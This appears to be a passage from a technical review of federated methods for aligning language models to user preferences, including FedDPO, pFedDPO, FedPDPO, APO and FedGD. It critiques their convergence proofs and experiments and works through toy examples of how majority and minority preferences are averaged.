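Let J(θ) be the total reward that a policy with weights θ earns, averaged over clients, and let θ* be the best weights. After T rounds with K clients, Fan and colleagues' theorem limits the expected shortfall:

J(θ*) − J(θ_avg) ≤ (L/μT) · [J(θ*) − J(θ₀)] + (G² + σ²)/(2μK) + (L/μ) · λH_max

θ₀ are the starting weights, and θ_avg is the average of the shared weights over all rounds. The theorem assumes that gradients change smoothly (L limits how fast), that they are never larger than G, that their noise has variance of at most σ², and that feedback never exceeds H_max in size. It also needs the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition, which says that the gradient is large wherever the policy is far from the best one. The constant μ measures how strongly this holds. Under this condition training can't get stuck at a mediocre policy. Fan and colleagues acknowledge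 that it is a strong assumption for reinforcement learning.

The first term shrinks with more rounds and the second with more clients. The second term depends on a doubtful step in the proof, which assumes that clients' updates are independent and zero on average, so they mostly cancel. But updates that improve a shared policy should point in similar directions rather than cancel.

The third term doesn't shrink with more rounds or clients, and it is so large that the theorem can hold even if the model has learned nothing from its users. Suppose the policy earns one reward per answer. Feedback can then add or subtract at most λH_max, so a policy that maximized the intrinsic reward and ignored users would fall short of the best policy by at most 2λH_max. The third term allows a shortfall that large whenever L is at least twice μ, which is true of all but very easy problems.

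Fan and colleagues also analyse a trade-off between personalization and global performance. They measure global performance by the intrinsic reward that the shared policy earns, and personalization by the KL divergence between a client's policy and the shared one, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The shared policy earns at least the average of what the clients' own policies earn, minus a penalty proportional to the average square root of this divergence. They conclude that a larger λ increases personalization in proportion to λ² and lowers global performance in proportion to λ. Their proofs only give upper limits on these changes, so performance might fall by less, or not at all.

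### Film ratings and film reviews

In Fan and colleagues' first experiment, the clients were ten users of the film site MovieLens. A small neural network predicted whether a user would give a film at least four stars. A program simulated the feedback by comparing predictions with the user's real ratings, plus some noise, and labeling them "too high", "too low" or "about right". It also compared pairs of films. Over five rounds, average accuracy rose from 62.9% to 77.7%. The model suited some users much better than others. In the last round, the rank correlation between predicted and real preferences ranged from 0.06 to 0.61 across users.

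Fan and colleagues define the accuracy figure as a weighted average of the clients' accuracies, but it is higher than any client's accuracy in the final round, where they report a range of 55.5% to 75.3%.

In the second experiment, five clients, each with about 10,000 IMDb film reviews, trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write positive reviews. The reward combined a sentiment classifier's score with a fluency score, and the weight on sentiment ranged from 0.1 to 0.9 across clients. The average reward rose from about 0.52 to 0.68 in five rounds and overtook that of a centrally trained model after about 1,500 samples. As expected, the client with the highest weight on sentiment had the largest gain in sentiment score and lost some fluency. Fan and colleagues ran the experiment with only one random seed.

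The clients' preferences gave different weights to sentiment, but all favored positive reviews.

### Local steps and client drift

FedDPO has a convergence theorem of its own, from Jiang (2026), in *Distributed Direct Preference Optimization*. Its main subject is client drift. During its local steps, each client's copy of the model moves towards what suits that client, and it moves further the longer the client trains before the next averaging. The theorem limits the squared gradient of the average loss, itself averaged over R rounds:

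average of ‖∇loss‖² ≤ 2Δ/(ηER) + 8Lηζ²/S + 16L²η²Eκ² + 16L²η²E²ζ²/S

Here E is the number of local steps per round, S the number of clients per round, η the learning rate, and L again limits how fast gradients change. The four terms read as follows:

- 2Δ/(ηER) is the work still to do. Δ is how far the average loss could fall from its starting value, and the term shrinks as the total number of local steps grows.
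- 8Lηζ²/S is the noise from training on small batches, where ζ² is its variance. More clients per round average it out.
- 16L²η²Eκ² is the drift from disagreement. κ² limits the average squared difference between one client's gradient and the gradient for everyone.
- 16L²η²E²ζ²/S is the batch noise that builds up over a client's local steps.

Suppose each client can run 600 local steps in total, either as 600 rounds of one step or as 100 rounds of six. The first term is the same either way, but with six steps per round the disagreement term is six times as large and the last term is 36 times as large. A lower learning rate reduces both drift terms but slows progress.

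The published proof doesn't fully support the disagreement term, because it doesn't cover users who disagree strongly. Jiang derives a bound that contains 2κ², a fixed amount that no choice of learning rate or local steps can reduce, and then absorbs it into the other terms "by choosing η small". But those terms shrink as η does, so they can only cover 2κ² if disagreement is small compared with batch noise. With five clients and three local steps, the noise variance would have to be more than 50 times κ². A better proof could probably remove the fixed amount, because disagreement can't slow FedDPO down when every client takes one step per round on all its data, which is equivalent to training on pooled data.

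Jiang's experiments don't test this case either. Five clients with 120 SHP pairs each trained DistilGPT-2, which has 82 million parameters. After 80 rounds, the gap to a zero gradient was about 0.87 with one local step per round, 0.096 with three and 0.039 with six. More local steps narrowed the gap each time, as expected, since six steps per round also means six times as much training. Jiang attributes the result to the very low learning rate, which keeps drift negligible. With a fixed total number of steps, the experiment could have shown how much training suffers when clients communicate less often. The SHP clients also had no opposing tastes, as in the FedBiscuit tests.

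### When clients' reference models diverge

Ye and colleagues' clients all use the same frozen reference model. In *Why Distributed LLM Post-Training and Decentralized Alignment Are Now Essential*, Jiang, Liu and Sarkar (2026) consider what happens when clients' reference models differ, a problem they call reference drift. It could arise, for example, if phones updated their reference models at different times.

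DPO implies a score of β log(π/π_ref) for each answer, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Two clients with identical policies but different reference models therefore score the same answer differently. If β is 0.1 and one client's reference model gives an answer twice the probability that the other's does, the scores differ by 0.07. The clients then train towards different targets, even if their users have the same preferences.

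As a remedy, Jiang and colleagues propose that every few rounds the server send all clients the current shared policy to use as their new reference. The policy can then move further from the original chatbot with each reset, whereas a fixed reference would keep it close. Clients also have to recompute any reference probabilities they have stored.

Jiang and colleagues' argument that reference drift can halt training is weaker. In their example, two users want opposite answers, and each user's reference slightly favours the answer that user prefers. The two gradients nearly cancel, so training stalls. The researchers write that this wouldn't happen with a shared reference, but if both clients start from the shared reference, as in FedDPO, their gradients cancel exactly. The opposite preferences cause the stall, so synchronizing the references wouldn't help.

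They also measured the effect on a very small scale. Five clients trained a GPT-2-style model with 16 million parameters from scratch for 50 rounds, using 120 preference pairs in total. In some runs there was no server, and each client exchanged weights with its two neighbours in a ring.

| Training | References | Final DPO loss |
|---|---|---|
| Central, on pooled data | one | 0.42 |
| No server | frozen at the start | 0.55 |
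| FedDPO | reset every four rounds | 0.62 |
| FedDPO | no synchronization | 0.68–0.70 |
| No server | reset every four rounds | 0.68–0.70 |

A policy that hasn't moved from its reference has a loss of 0.69, so FedDPO without resets learned almost nothing. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to reference drift. The runs without a server don't fit this explanation well, because in those runs frozen references gave the best result of any distributed method and resets stopped progress. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the resets came too often for a ring, where weights spread slowly.

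The two FedDPO runs are also hard to compare. Clients that keep their starting reference, as in Ye and colleagues' design, have nothing to synchronize, and Jiang and colleagues don't explain how the references came to differ. Each reset also makes the policy and the reference identical, which would return the loss to 0.69 if Jiang and colleagues measured it against the new reference. They present these results as a demonstration and warn against generalizing from them. For now, the safest course seems to be to give every client the same reference and keep it fixed, as Ye and colleagues originally did.

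### What the guarantees promise when users want opposite things

Jiang's theorem shows that training approaches a point where the gradient of the average loss is zero, and Fan and colleagues' theorem shows that it approaches the highest average reward. Because both theorems are about averages, they don't show how well the resulting model suits any particular user.

If half the users prefer a formal answer and half prefer a warm one, the average DPO loss, like the reward loss, is lowest at a margin of zero, where training starts. A run that never changed the model would satisfy Jiang's bound perfectly without adapting the model to either group's preference.

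An uneven split gives a more extreme result. In the earlier example of three users against one, the best shared reward model has a margin of log 3 and gives the majority's choice a probability of 0.75. DPO turns the same margin into a much larger change in behaviour. The policy reaches a margin of log 3 when

β log [π(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x)] − β log [π(y₂|x)/π_ref(y₂|x)] = log 3

where y₁ is the majority's answer. Training therefore multiplies the odds of y₁ over y₂ by 3^(1/β). With β at 0.1, that is 3¹⁰, or about 59,000. If the reference wrote both answers equally often, the fully trained policy would almost never write the one that the fourth user wants. In practice training stops well before this point, but it is the point that the average loss favours.

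FedRLHF behaves similarly. If three users rate the formal answer +1 and the warm answer −1, and the fourth user does the reverse, the formal answer's average rating is 0.5 and the warm one's is −0.5. The policy then gets the highest average reward by always writing the formal answer, unless the intrinsic reward favours the warm one strongly enough.

Jiang and colleagues write that averaging conflicting preferences gives a model that satisfies no client well. This is true when clients are evenly split, but when the split is uneven, the model can satisfy the majority very well and the minority not at all. More rounds, fewer local steps and lower learning rates only bring the model closer to this outcome. Serving the minority too requires some weights to differ between users, for example in a private adapter stored on each user's phone.

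## pFedDPO and FedPDPO, a shared model with a private adapter for each user

FedDPO gives every user the same chatbot. Two systems extend it by having the server average some of the trained weights while each client keeps the rest private. *Personalized Federated Direct Preference Optimization via LoRA Adapters* (Jiang and Sarkar, 2026) proposes pFedDPO, in which the server averages the whole language model and each client keeps a private LoRA adapter. In *FedPDPO* (Zhu, Yi and colleagues, 2026), the server averages the LoRA adapter instead, and each client keeps a private output layer and two smaller parts.

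### Which weights leave the phone

Both papers include experiments on DistilGPT-2, which has 82 million weights, so the two designs are easy to compare. The upload figures are based on two bytes per weight.

| | pFedDPO | FedPDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Server averages | whole base model (82 million weights) | LoRA adapter (0.3 million) |
| Client keeps private | LoRA adapter (0.15 million) | output layer (38 million), bottleneck adapter (0.4 million), reward head (0.2 million) |
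| Frozen | nothing | base model, except the output layer |
| Order of training | base model and adapter together | private parts first, then LoRA adapter |
| Upload per client and round | 164 MB | 0.6 MB |

In a pFedDPO round, each participating client downloads the current base model, adds its own adapter from local storage, and trains both for three local steps. It returns only the change in the base model, and the server takes a plain average of the clients' changes.

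A FedPDPO client downloads the shared adapter and keeps it frozen while training its private components for one pass through its preference pairs. The client then freezes the private components, trains the shared adapter, and sends it back. The server weights each client's adapter by the client's number of pairs. The private bottleneck adapter compresses the model's last internal state from 768 numbers to 256, expands it back to 768, and adds the result to the original state. The private output layer then turns the sum into a probability for every possible next token.

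The order of training probably matters. FedPDPO trains its private components first, so they can fit what is specific to the client before the shared adapter learns from what remains. pFedDPO trains its private adapter together with a base model that has more than 500 times as many weights, and it has no mechanism for directing a user's tastes into the adapter.

pFedDPO also gives up most of what LoRA saves, because the base model isn't frozen. Jiang and Sarkar write that their method sends no more data than FedDPO, which is true of Jiang's version, where clients train the full model. But the original FedDPO of Ye and colleagues sends an 8 MB adapter. With their base model of 6.7 billion weights, a pFedDPO client would upload about 13 GB per round and download as much again.

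### What the private adapter does to the shared weights

Under FedDPO, when one user prefers the formal answer and another prefers the warm one, their opposing pulls on the shared weights cancel out because each has a slope of 0.5.

If each user has a private adapter, one adapter can move the margin to +3 in favour of the formal answer, and the other can move it to −3. Each user's loss then falls from 0.69 to 0.05, and the slope of the loss, which scales that user's gradient on the shared weights, falls from 0.5 to 0.05. The shared weights can then learn what the two users agree on.

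pFedDPO's objective expresses this idea:

F(θ) = (1/N) Σ_i min_φ L_i(θ, φ)

L_i(θ, φ) is client i's DPO loss with shared weights θ and private adapter φ, and N is the number of clients. The best shared weights give the lowest average loss across clients when each client uses the adapter that minimizes its own loss with those weights.

Jiang and Sarkar apply Jiang's convergence theorem for FedDPO to this new objective and get

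average of ‖∇F‖² ≤ 2Δ/(ηER) + 8Lηζ²/S + 16L²η²Eκ_eff² + 16L²η²E²ζ²/S + Cε

The symbols have the same meaning as in Jiang's bound, except that L and Δ now describe F. The disagreement between clients, κ², is replaced by κ_eff², the disagreement that remains after each client has trained its adapter as well as possible. The new term Cε accounts for adapters that are not trained that well. It could be substantial, since an adapter gets only three steps before the base model changes.

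Under the theorem, pFedDPO is better only if the adapters reduce disagreement by enough to outweigh their drawbacks, which Jiang and Sarkar can't guarantee. Their proof that κ_eff² is smaller than κ² requires the clients' adapters to change the weights along roughly the same directions. The two users above may meet this requirement, because they disagree along a single dimension and their adapters could make opposite changes along the same direction, but users who differ in unrelated ways may not. The adapters also modify only the attention layers, so they can't account for disagreement that affects the rest of the network.

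Jiang and Sarkar call the disagreement term in FedDPO's bound an irreducible floor, but a lower learning rate shrinks it. The proof of the new theorem also has the same gap as Jiang's proof, and here the missing amount is 2κ_eff².

### A lower gradient norm and the same accuracy

The main experiment used five clients with 120 SHP pairs each. After 80 rounds, the results were:

| | FedDPO | pFedDPO |
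|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| Training loss | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Accuracy on training pairs | 82% | 80% |

The gradient norm measures how strongly the data still pushes the shared weights to change. pFedDPO's low norm means that its shared weights have almost stopped changing, which is what the theorem covers. It doesn't mean that any user gets better answers. In the two-user example, the norm falls because each adapter fits its user's pairs, and it would fall just as far if the adapters had memorized those pairs.

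pFedDPO is slightly behind on accuracy, which is closer to what users care about. It did lead on HH-RLHF, with about 95% against FedDPO's 92%, but that lead is also doubtful because Jiang and Sarkar's client-by-client results for pFedDPO average only 90–92%.

Neither accuracy figure can show whether personalization works. Jiang and Sarkar measured accuracy on the pairs the clients had trained on. They also divided the pairs among clients at random, so the clients had no distinct tastes for the adapters to learn, although the paper describes the data as non-IID, meaning that it differs systematically between clients. The reported SHP loss of 0.05 also seems too low for the reported accuracy. A wrongly ranked pair has a DPO loss of at least 0.69, so a model that gets 18% of its training pairs wrong should have an average loss of at least 0.12. Perhaps the loss and the accuracy come from different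 pairs.

Jiang and Sarkar also found that disagreement between the clients' gradients fell by 85–90% on SHP and by about half on HH-RLHF. They acknowledge that ordinary training could have caused the decline, because they never measured the gradients with the adapters switched off. When only one client took part in each round, pFedDPO's advantage in gradient norm disappeared on SHP.

A more informative experiment would give clients opposing preferences, hold out some of each client's preference pairs for testing, and swap the adapters between clients. If accuracy on those pairs didn't fall after the swap, the adapters would have learned nothing specific to each client.

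### FedPDPO's second reward

Earlier work found that DPO's implicit reward, the score computed for an answer from the policy's own probabilities, often ranks answers poorly when they differ from those in training. Zhu and colleagues start from this weakness, which they expect to be worse when clients' data vary widely.

Their remedy is the reward head, a small network that averages the model's internal states over an answer and outputs a score h(x, y), as an ordinary reward model does. Training then uses a combined margin:

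Δ = Δ_policy + w · s · Δ_head

loss = −log σ(βΔ)

Δ_policy is DPO's usual difference between the two log-ratios, and Δ_head is h(x, y⁺) − h(x, y⁻). The factor s rescales the head's margins to the same average size as the policy's. The weight w rises from 0.5 to 1.5 during training, so the head supplies about a third of the combined margin at first and 60% at the end.

After training, the policy writes answers without the head, and Zhu and colleagues measure accuracy by checking whether the policy gives the preferred answer a higher probability. Any benefit from the head must therefore come from the layers the two heads share, which learn features useful for both scoring and writing answers. This is plausible, but the paper's theorems don't demonstrate it. They show that the combined margin still fits the Bradley-Terry formula, which would be true even if the head didn't help.

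The experiments compare FedPDPO with FedDPO and four personalized methods, all trained with DPO. Two of the four, FedPer and FedRep, also keep some layers private. The table shows accuracy on held-out pairs, in percent:

| Data | Clients | FedDPO | Best other baseline | FedPDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 3 | 82.7 | 83.4 | 87.4 |
| IMDB film reviews | 10 | 76.5 | 80.4 | 85.2 |
| Secure and insecure code | 3 | 93.5 | 95.2 | 96.9 |
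| Secure and insecure code | 11 | 84.1 | 88.3 | 92.8 |
| A different dataset per client | 3 | 68.3 | 70.6 | 73.4 |

In the last row, one client held questions answered from the web (WebGPT), one held Python tasks (PyDPO) and one held general instructions (UltraFeedback). FedPDPO had a similar lead there with the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama, reaching 76.6% against 74.2% for the best baseline. The web questions remained hard for every method. DistilGPT-2 with FedPDPO got 58.9% of them right, compared with 50% for guessing.

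These results are much more reliable than pFedDPO's because they come from held-out pairs and five repeated runs. But the clients again don't disagree about what is better. On IMDB, the preferred text is always the more positive one, and the clients differ in how obvious the difference is. The code clients use different programming languages, but all of them prefer secure code. FedPDPO seems to handle clients with different kinds of data well, but whether it can handle clients with opposite preferences is still unknown.

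It's also unclear how much the private parts contribute. With ten IMDB clients, removing the reward head lowered accuracy from 85.2% to 81.9%, and removing the bottleneck adapter lowered it to 82.4%. Zhu and colleagues didn't try a shared reward head or a shared output layer, so the gain may come from having a second reward rather than from keeping it private. With three IMDB clients, FedPer and FedRep did slightly worse than FedDPO, so private layers alone don't always help. FedPDPO also makes an extra pass through the data in each round to train its private parts. No client trained alone, so the experiments don't show whether the Python client gained anything from the other two.

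### Choosing whom to learn from

Both systems average the shared weights across all participants. *Collaborative Personalized Preference Alignment for LLMs under Data Deficiency* (Yang, Yuan and Yang, 2026) introduces Approximate Pareto Optimality (APO), which instead chooses which users learn from each other. APO is for users with only about 20 examples. It trains an aligner, a model that rewrites a chatbot's answer to suit the user.

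APO describes a user by weights on named objectives, such as 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety. The user supplies these weights, and the method doesn't infer them from choices. Each training pair also needs a label for one objective, such as which answer is safer, so a tap on the preferred draft would not be enough to create a pair.

Before training, each client computes the starting model's loss on each objective and multiplies it by the user's weight for that objective. Suppose the losses are 0.6 for helpfulness and 0.9 for safety. For the user above, the weighted losses are 0.42 and 0.27, so helpfulness needs more improvement. For a user who weights the objectives equally, they are 0.30 and 0.45, so safety needs more improvement. APO puts these two users in different groups because each group contains only users whose weighted losses have the same order.

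It then splits the groups further with an adjustment vector, which has one entry for each objective j:

a_j = λ_j (log(m q_j) − D)

λ_j is the user's weight, m is the number of objectives, and q_j is objective j's share of the total weighted loss. D is the KL divergence between these shares and an even split. The first user's vector is (0.12, −0.08), which means that training should work harder on helpfulness and can ease off on safety. Users with similar vectors stay together, and the splitting stops at a preset number of groups.

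Each group trains its own aligner adapter by federated averaging. At every local step, the client looks for an update that doesn't worsen the objective with the largest weighted loss, though it may slightly worsen the others. A short second stage prepares the adapter for fine-tuning on a few examples.

The tests used 3-billion-parameter Llama and Qwen models. There were 131 training clients on Fed-ChatbotPA, a dataset built from Chatbot Arena, and 95 on UltraFeedback. A reward model, ArmoRM, scored the rewritten answers on each objective, and Yang and colleagues combined the scores with the user's weights on a scale from 0 to 1.

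A preliminary test suggests that learning from other clients helps. It used 15 clients with 20 examples each and measured hypervolume, which reflects the range and quality of the trade-offs a model can reach. Hypervolume was 0.728 when clients trained alone and 0.820 when they began from a shared starting point. In the main results, most of the gain on UltraFeedback with Qwen came from ordinary federated averaging (FedAvg). The untrained model scored 0.37, a FedAvg model further trained on the user's 20 examples scored 0.61, and APO scored 0.67. On Fed-ChatbotPA with Llama, the three scores were 0.72, 0.76 and 0.83.

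APO's typical advantage over FedAvg is probably smaller than these figures suggest. For Llama on UltraFeedback, APO scored 0.79 in the main table. This matches the best scores in a separate test of the grouping method, but the average in that test was 0.72. Across several saved checkpoints, Llama's average gain over FedAvg was 1.8 points out of 100 on UltraFeedback and 3.3 on Fed-ChatbotPA.

Grouping users by their stated weights alone lowered the average slightly, from 0.72 to 0.70, though it did better in two of the eight groups. With five test users per group, this difference could easily be chance. Yang and colleagues describe the FedAvg baseline inconsistently, once as a single starting model and once as sharing APO's whole first stage, so it's hard to tell how much grouping helps.

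The clients were also artificial. Yang and colleagues drew the examples at random and divided them evenly among the clients, so the experiments test whether an aligner can follow a stated set of weights but not whether it can discover what a person likes.

### One user with 20 pairs

Suppose the user who tapped the warm draft now has 20 preference pairs, and most other users prefer formal answers.

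With pFedDPO, she counts as much as any other client in the average, but the majority still pulls the base model towards formality, and her adapter has to counteract that. If she took part in all 80 rounds with Jiang and Sarkar's settings, her phone would train on her 20 pairs 48 times, which risks memorizing them. It would also upload about 13 GB in total, even with a model as small as DistilGPT-2.

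FedPDPO's uploads over 20 rounds come to about 12 MB. Her pairs would have almost no influence on the shared adapter, because if nine other clients had 900 pairs each, as in the IMDB experiment, her weight in the average would be 0.25%. Her private output layer could still capture her taste for warmth, but her phone would be fitting 39 million private weights to 20 pairs. Clients in Zhu and colleagues' experiments had hundreds or thousands of pairs each.

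APO best suits the amount of data she has. She would start from her group's adapter and take three steps on batches of eight pairs, which is roughly one pass through her data. But warmth would have to be one of the named objectives. If the only objectives were helpfulness and safety, she could not ask for warm answers, and the system might group her with people who like formal ones.

The differences are larger for a new user who joins after training has ended. With pFedDPO, she starts with the shared base model and a blank adapter, which initially has no effect. The base model was trained with other people's adapters, so it may suit her less well than plain FedDPO's model until she has trained her own. With FedPDPO, she gets the shared adapter but needs a new output layer and bottleneck adapter, and the shared adapter was trained only with other clients' versions of these. Neither team tested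 a new user. Yang and colleagues did, and all their main scores come from users who took no part in the shared training. For someone with 20 preference pairs, the best-supported approach so far is therefore a good shared starting point and a few local training steps, rather than a large set of private weights.

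## FedGD, one averaged reward model as the starting point for each user

When half the users want the opposite of what the other half want, a shared reward model ranks answers no better than chance. The idea behind FedBiscuit's groups is to give each camp its own starting model. Kim and colleagues tested whether separate starting models are necessary. In their simulations, ten local training steps turned a shared model at chance level into personal models that were correct about 93% of the time, slightly more often than models trained only on like-minded users. They built FedGD (federated learning with group debiasing) to preserve this effect when one camp outnumbers the other.

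In *An Empirical Study of Personalized Federated Learning*, Matsuda, Sasaki and colleagues (2022) found that in ordinary federated learning, a shared model with local fine-tuning often outperforms methods designed for personalization. But the most accurate shared model isn't always the best starting point for fine-tuning. In *Improving Federated Learning Personalization via Model Agnostic Meta Learning*, Jiang, Konečný and colleagues (2019) trained a model on the handwriting of 2,500 people and fine-tuned it for 900 others. Further training with one local step per round raised the shared model's accuracy from 74.4% to 83.2%, but lowered accuracy after fine-tuning from 88.4% to 87.6%. The people in this test all agreed on which letter was which, so it doesn't show what happens when users give opposite labels.

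### What averaging keeps and what it cancels

Kim and colleagues divide a client's task into detecting how two answers differ, for example in formality, and learning which one the user prefers. They claim that averaging the clients' models reinforces the first skill, because every client needs and learns it regardless of its user's taste, while opposite preferences cancel out.

The cancelling is easy to see in a reward with a single weight, r(x, y) = w · s(y), where s(y) is 1 for a formal answer and 0 for a warm one. The margin of formal over warm is w, so the best shared weight is the best shared margin from the earlier examples. It is 0 when users split evenly and ln 3 ≈ 1.10 when three prefer formal answers and one prefers warm ones.

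Suppose the fourth user fine-tunes the model alone, with a learning rate of 1. Her loss is −log σ(−w), whose slope is σ(w). From w = 0, she reaches −0.5 in one step, and the model ranks the pair correctly for her. From w = 1.10, she needs two steps, reaching 0.35 and then −0.24.

This toy example takes the formality detector s(y) as given, but learning it is the harder part of the job. If a margin near zero were enough, an untrained model would be an equally good starting point. The example also assumes that FedAvg minimizes the combined loss, which isn't generally true when clients take many local steps. If local training moved the clients' weights to 5 and −5, the 3:1 average would be 0.75 × 5 − 0.25 × 5 = 2.5 rather than 1.10.

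Adding a second weight shows how the detector can improve while the sides cancel. Let the margin be b · w, where b is how strongly the early layers register formality and w is the side that the last layer takes. One formal and one warm user both start from b = 0.1 and w = 0, again with a learning rate of 1:

- After one local step, w is +0.05 for the formal user and −0.05 for the warm user. Neither has changed b, because its gradient is proportional to w, which was zero. Averaging at this point returns b = 0.1 and w = 0, so the round has achieved nothing.
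- After a second local step, b is about 0.125 for both users, since a stronger signal helps each of them whichever way they use it. The average is now b = 0.125 and w = 0.

*FedAvg with Fine Tuning* (Collins, Hassani and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this for linear regression where clients share a set of features but weight them differently. With two or more local steps per round, FedAvg approaches the shared features exponentially fast if the clients' weightings are varied enough. With one step per round, the update to the features depends on the clients only through their average weighting, and for some targets FedAvg never gets close to the shared features. The proof assumes exact gradients and a squared-error loss, so it supports the idea for reward models but doesn't guarantee it.

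In Collins and colleagues' simulation, training with one step per round drove the gradient of the average loss to zero and FedAvg did not, but FedAvg's model had the lower error after a new client fine-tuned it. The convergence theorems for FedDPO bound this same gradient, so a good result by their measure is weak evidence of how well a model will personalize. The theorems also treat client drift only as harmful, whereas here the clients can improve the shared features because each moves towards its own side.

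Kim and colleagues' own tests support this. They let clients take 1, 5, 15 or 30 local steps before each averaging, and accuracy after personalization rose with the number of steps. Most of the benefit disappeared when the learning rate was ten times lower. Each client's model apparently has to move a fair distance towards that client's preferences before the server averages the models.

### Gradient quotient and headroom

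Kim and colleagues use two measures to judge a starting model before a client fine-tunes it. The gradient quotient measures how much the client's gradient changes after one step:

GQ(c, l) = (1/n_l) Σ_j | g_j(θ − η g(θ)) / g_j(θ) − 1 |

Here g(θ) is the gradient of client c's loss over all its training pairs, η is the learning rate, and j runs over the n_l adapter weights in layer l. The client takes one step, computes the gradient again, and averages the relative change over the weights. If the gradients of two weights change from (1, 1) to (2, 1), the quotient is 0.5. A low value means the next step will continue in much the same direction.

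The measure comes from *MetaInit*, in which Dauphin and Schoenholz used it to find good random starting weights for neural networks. They added a small constant to the denominator to handle gradients close to zero. Kim and colleagues' printed formula has no such constant, so a few weights with tiny gradients could dominate the average.

Headroom concerns a single held-out pair. It estimates how far one step on the client's training data will move that pair's reward margin m:

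H(x, y⁺, y⁻) = −η ⟨∇m(x, y⁺, y⁻), g(θ)⟩

The angle brackets denote a dot product. Headroom is positive when the step moves the margin towards the user's actual choice. If headroom stayed at 0.3 per step, it would take about eight steps to correct a pair with a margin of −2.4 and 90 to correct one with a margin of −27.

### Forty simulated users

For the main test, GPT-4o-mini wrote two answers to each of 52,000 prompts. Half of the pairs contrasted an elementary explanation with a PhD-level one, and the other half a humorous answer with a serious one. Each of forty simulated clients received 650 pairs of each kind and labelled them by fixed rules. The clients formed four groups of ten, one for each combination of rules. Each client set aside 50 pairs for validation and 50 for testing.

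The model was Qwen2-0.5B with a LoRA adapter. Kim and colleagues call it a reward model, but they reuse FedBis's binary selector and treat its two outputs as scores. Training ran for 200 rounds, with five clients per round each taking 30 local steps. They also trained five comparison models centrally for the same number of updates, one on all users' pairs and the other four each on the pairs of one true group.

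| Starting model | Accuracy before fine-tuning | After 10 local steps | Average margin on wrong pairs | Wrong pairs corrected | Gradient quotient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One central model | 50.5% | 52.2% | −15.8 | 21% | 1.14 |
| Separate model for each true group | 92.2% | 91.5% | −12.4 | 26% | 0.86 |
| FedAvg | 50.4% | 93.5% | −2.3 | 92% | 0.10 |

FedAvg's jump from 50.4% to 93.5% is good evidence for both halves of the claim. The small margins suggest that the sides had mostly cancelled each other out. The model must also have learned to recognize the styles, because clients that started with an untrained adapter were still at 50% after ten steps and only 58% after 80. Needing few steps matters on a phone, where each step takes time and drains the battery.

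FedAvg's lead over the separate models is much less striking. The separate models scored 92.2% without fine-tuning, against FedAvg's 93.5%, a difference of 25 pairs out of the 2,000 in the test sets. Kim and colleagues also trained the separate models centrally and on less varied data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of either difference. *Global Federated Learning Strategies for Building Efficient Personalized Models*, the lead author's doctoral dissertation, contains a fairer comparison. The separate models there also came from federated averaging, within the true groups, and each client took part about as often as it would have in training the shared model. The shared model still overtook them after a little local fine-tuning.

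Kim and colleagues attribute the fast adaptation to flatness, meaning a low gradient quotient. They argue that the slope of the loss changes slowly near a margin of zero. But the loss −log σ(m) is most curved at m = 0 and nearly straight at a margin of −16 or +16. The quotient measures relative change, so the separate models may score badly partly because they already get most pairs right and have little gradient left. Distance from a margin of zero seems a simpler explanation for much of the result, since a pair at −2.3 needs a much smaller change to become correct than a pair at −12 or −16.

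### When one side outnumbers the other

Kim and colleagues then changed the group sizes to 15, 15, 5 and 5, so that 30 clients preferred elementary answers and 10 preferred PhD-level ones. After 200 rounds, FedAvg's model scored 61.8% both before and after ten local steps. Almost all of its wrong pairs (97%) had positive headroom, so local steps moved the model in the right direction, but the pairs started so far from correct, with an average margin of −27, that ten steps corrected only 2% of them.

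The remedy changed only which clients took part. In each round, the server picked one client from each true group and a fifth client at random. The average margin on wrong pairs shrank to −3.7, and accuracy rose from 55.0% to 92.4% in ten steps.

The 3:1 split explains only part of the failure. Before fine-tuning, FedAvg's model was right on 98% of pairs in the elementary-and-humorous group and on about 10% in the PhD-and-serious group. A model that always chose elementary and humorous answers would score 100% and 0% in those groups, 50% in the other two, and 62.5% overall, close to the 61.8% that Kim and colleagues measured. So the model had also learned to favour humorous answers. Under the cancellation argument, that preference should have stayed near zero, because 20 clients preferred humorous answers and 20 preferred serious ones.

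Which side the model favours may depend heavily on which five clients took part in the last few rounds. Possibly, too, one side of the humour question was easier for the base model to learn. The model from the balanced test also favoured humorous answers, though by much smaller margins.

In the dissertation's test of unequal groups, the groups had 5, 15, 15 and 5 clients, arranged so that the elementary and humour questions each still divided the clients 20 to 20. Plain FedAvg remained the best starting point, which supports the view that the split on each question matters more than the group sizes.

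### How FedGD finds the groups

A real server doesn't know its users' groups. FedGD spends the first half of training finding them and the second half training the model that users will receive:

1. The server keeps several experts, which are trial models with one group of clients each, and one reference model. It begins by assigning clients to experts at random.
2. In each round it samples clients so that every current group has an equal chance of being represented, whatever its size. Each sampled client trains its own group's expert.
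3. The server moves each expert 60% of the way towards the average of all the models that its clients have returned since the last regrouping. The reference model becomes the plain average of everything returned in that round.
4. Every 20 rounds, each client tries all the experts on its validation pairs and joins the one with the lowest loss. The server then resets every expert to the reference model, so that none keeps what it learned from former members.
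5. After 200 rounds the server fixes the groups and discards the experts and the reference model.
6. It trains a new model from a fresh adapter for another 200 rounds, sampling the groups equally. It averages the returned models within each group, weighted by data, and then gives every group's average the same weight.
7. Each client fine-tunes the result on its own pairs.

Unlike FedBiscuit, FedGD lets the groups differ in size and uses them only to decide whom to sample and how to weight them.

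With four experts, FedGD recovered the four true groups exactly. The assignments settled by about round 100 with unequal groups and round 140 with equal ones. With equal groups, accuracy after ten steps was 94.6% when Kim and colleagues started the final model afresh, but 88.0% when they continued from the reference model, presumably because the reference model had learned from many rounds of unreliable grouping.

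FedGD also works with the wrong number of experts. With two, it separated the clients who wanted elementary answers from those who wanted PhD-level ones, the only question on which clients were unevenly split, and reached 91.0% after ten steps. With three, it reached 92.8%, slightly above the 92.4% for four. The result for three is surprising because two of the groups preferred elementary answers and one preferred PhD-level ones, so sampling the groups equally still left a 2:1 majority, which apparently did no harm. Either a majority starts to do harm somewhere between 2:1 and 3:1, or the bad result for plain FedAvg was partly due to chance.

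As in FedBiscuit, regrouping adds communication. Kim and colleagues don't count this when they describe the communication per round as matched. With 40 clients and four experts, ten regroupings add 1,600 adapter downloads to the 2,000 in ordinary training. Each client's choice of expert also reveals to the server which users have similar tastes.

### Twice as many rounds

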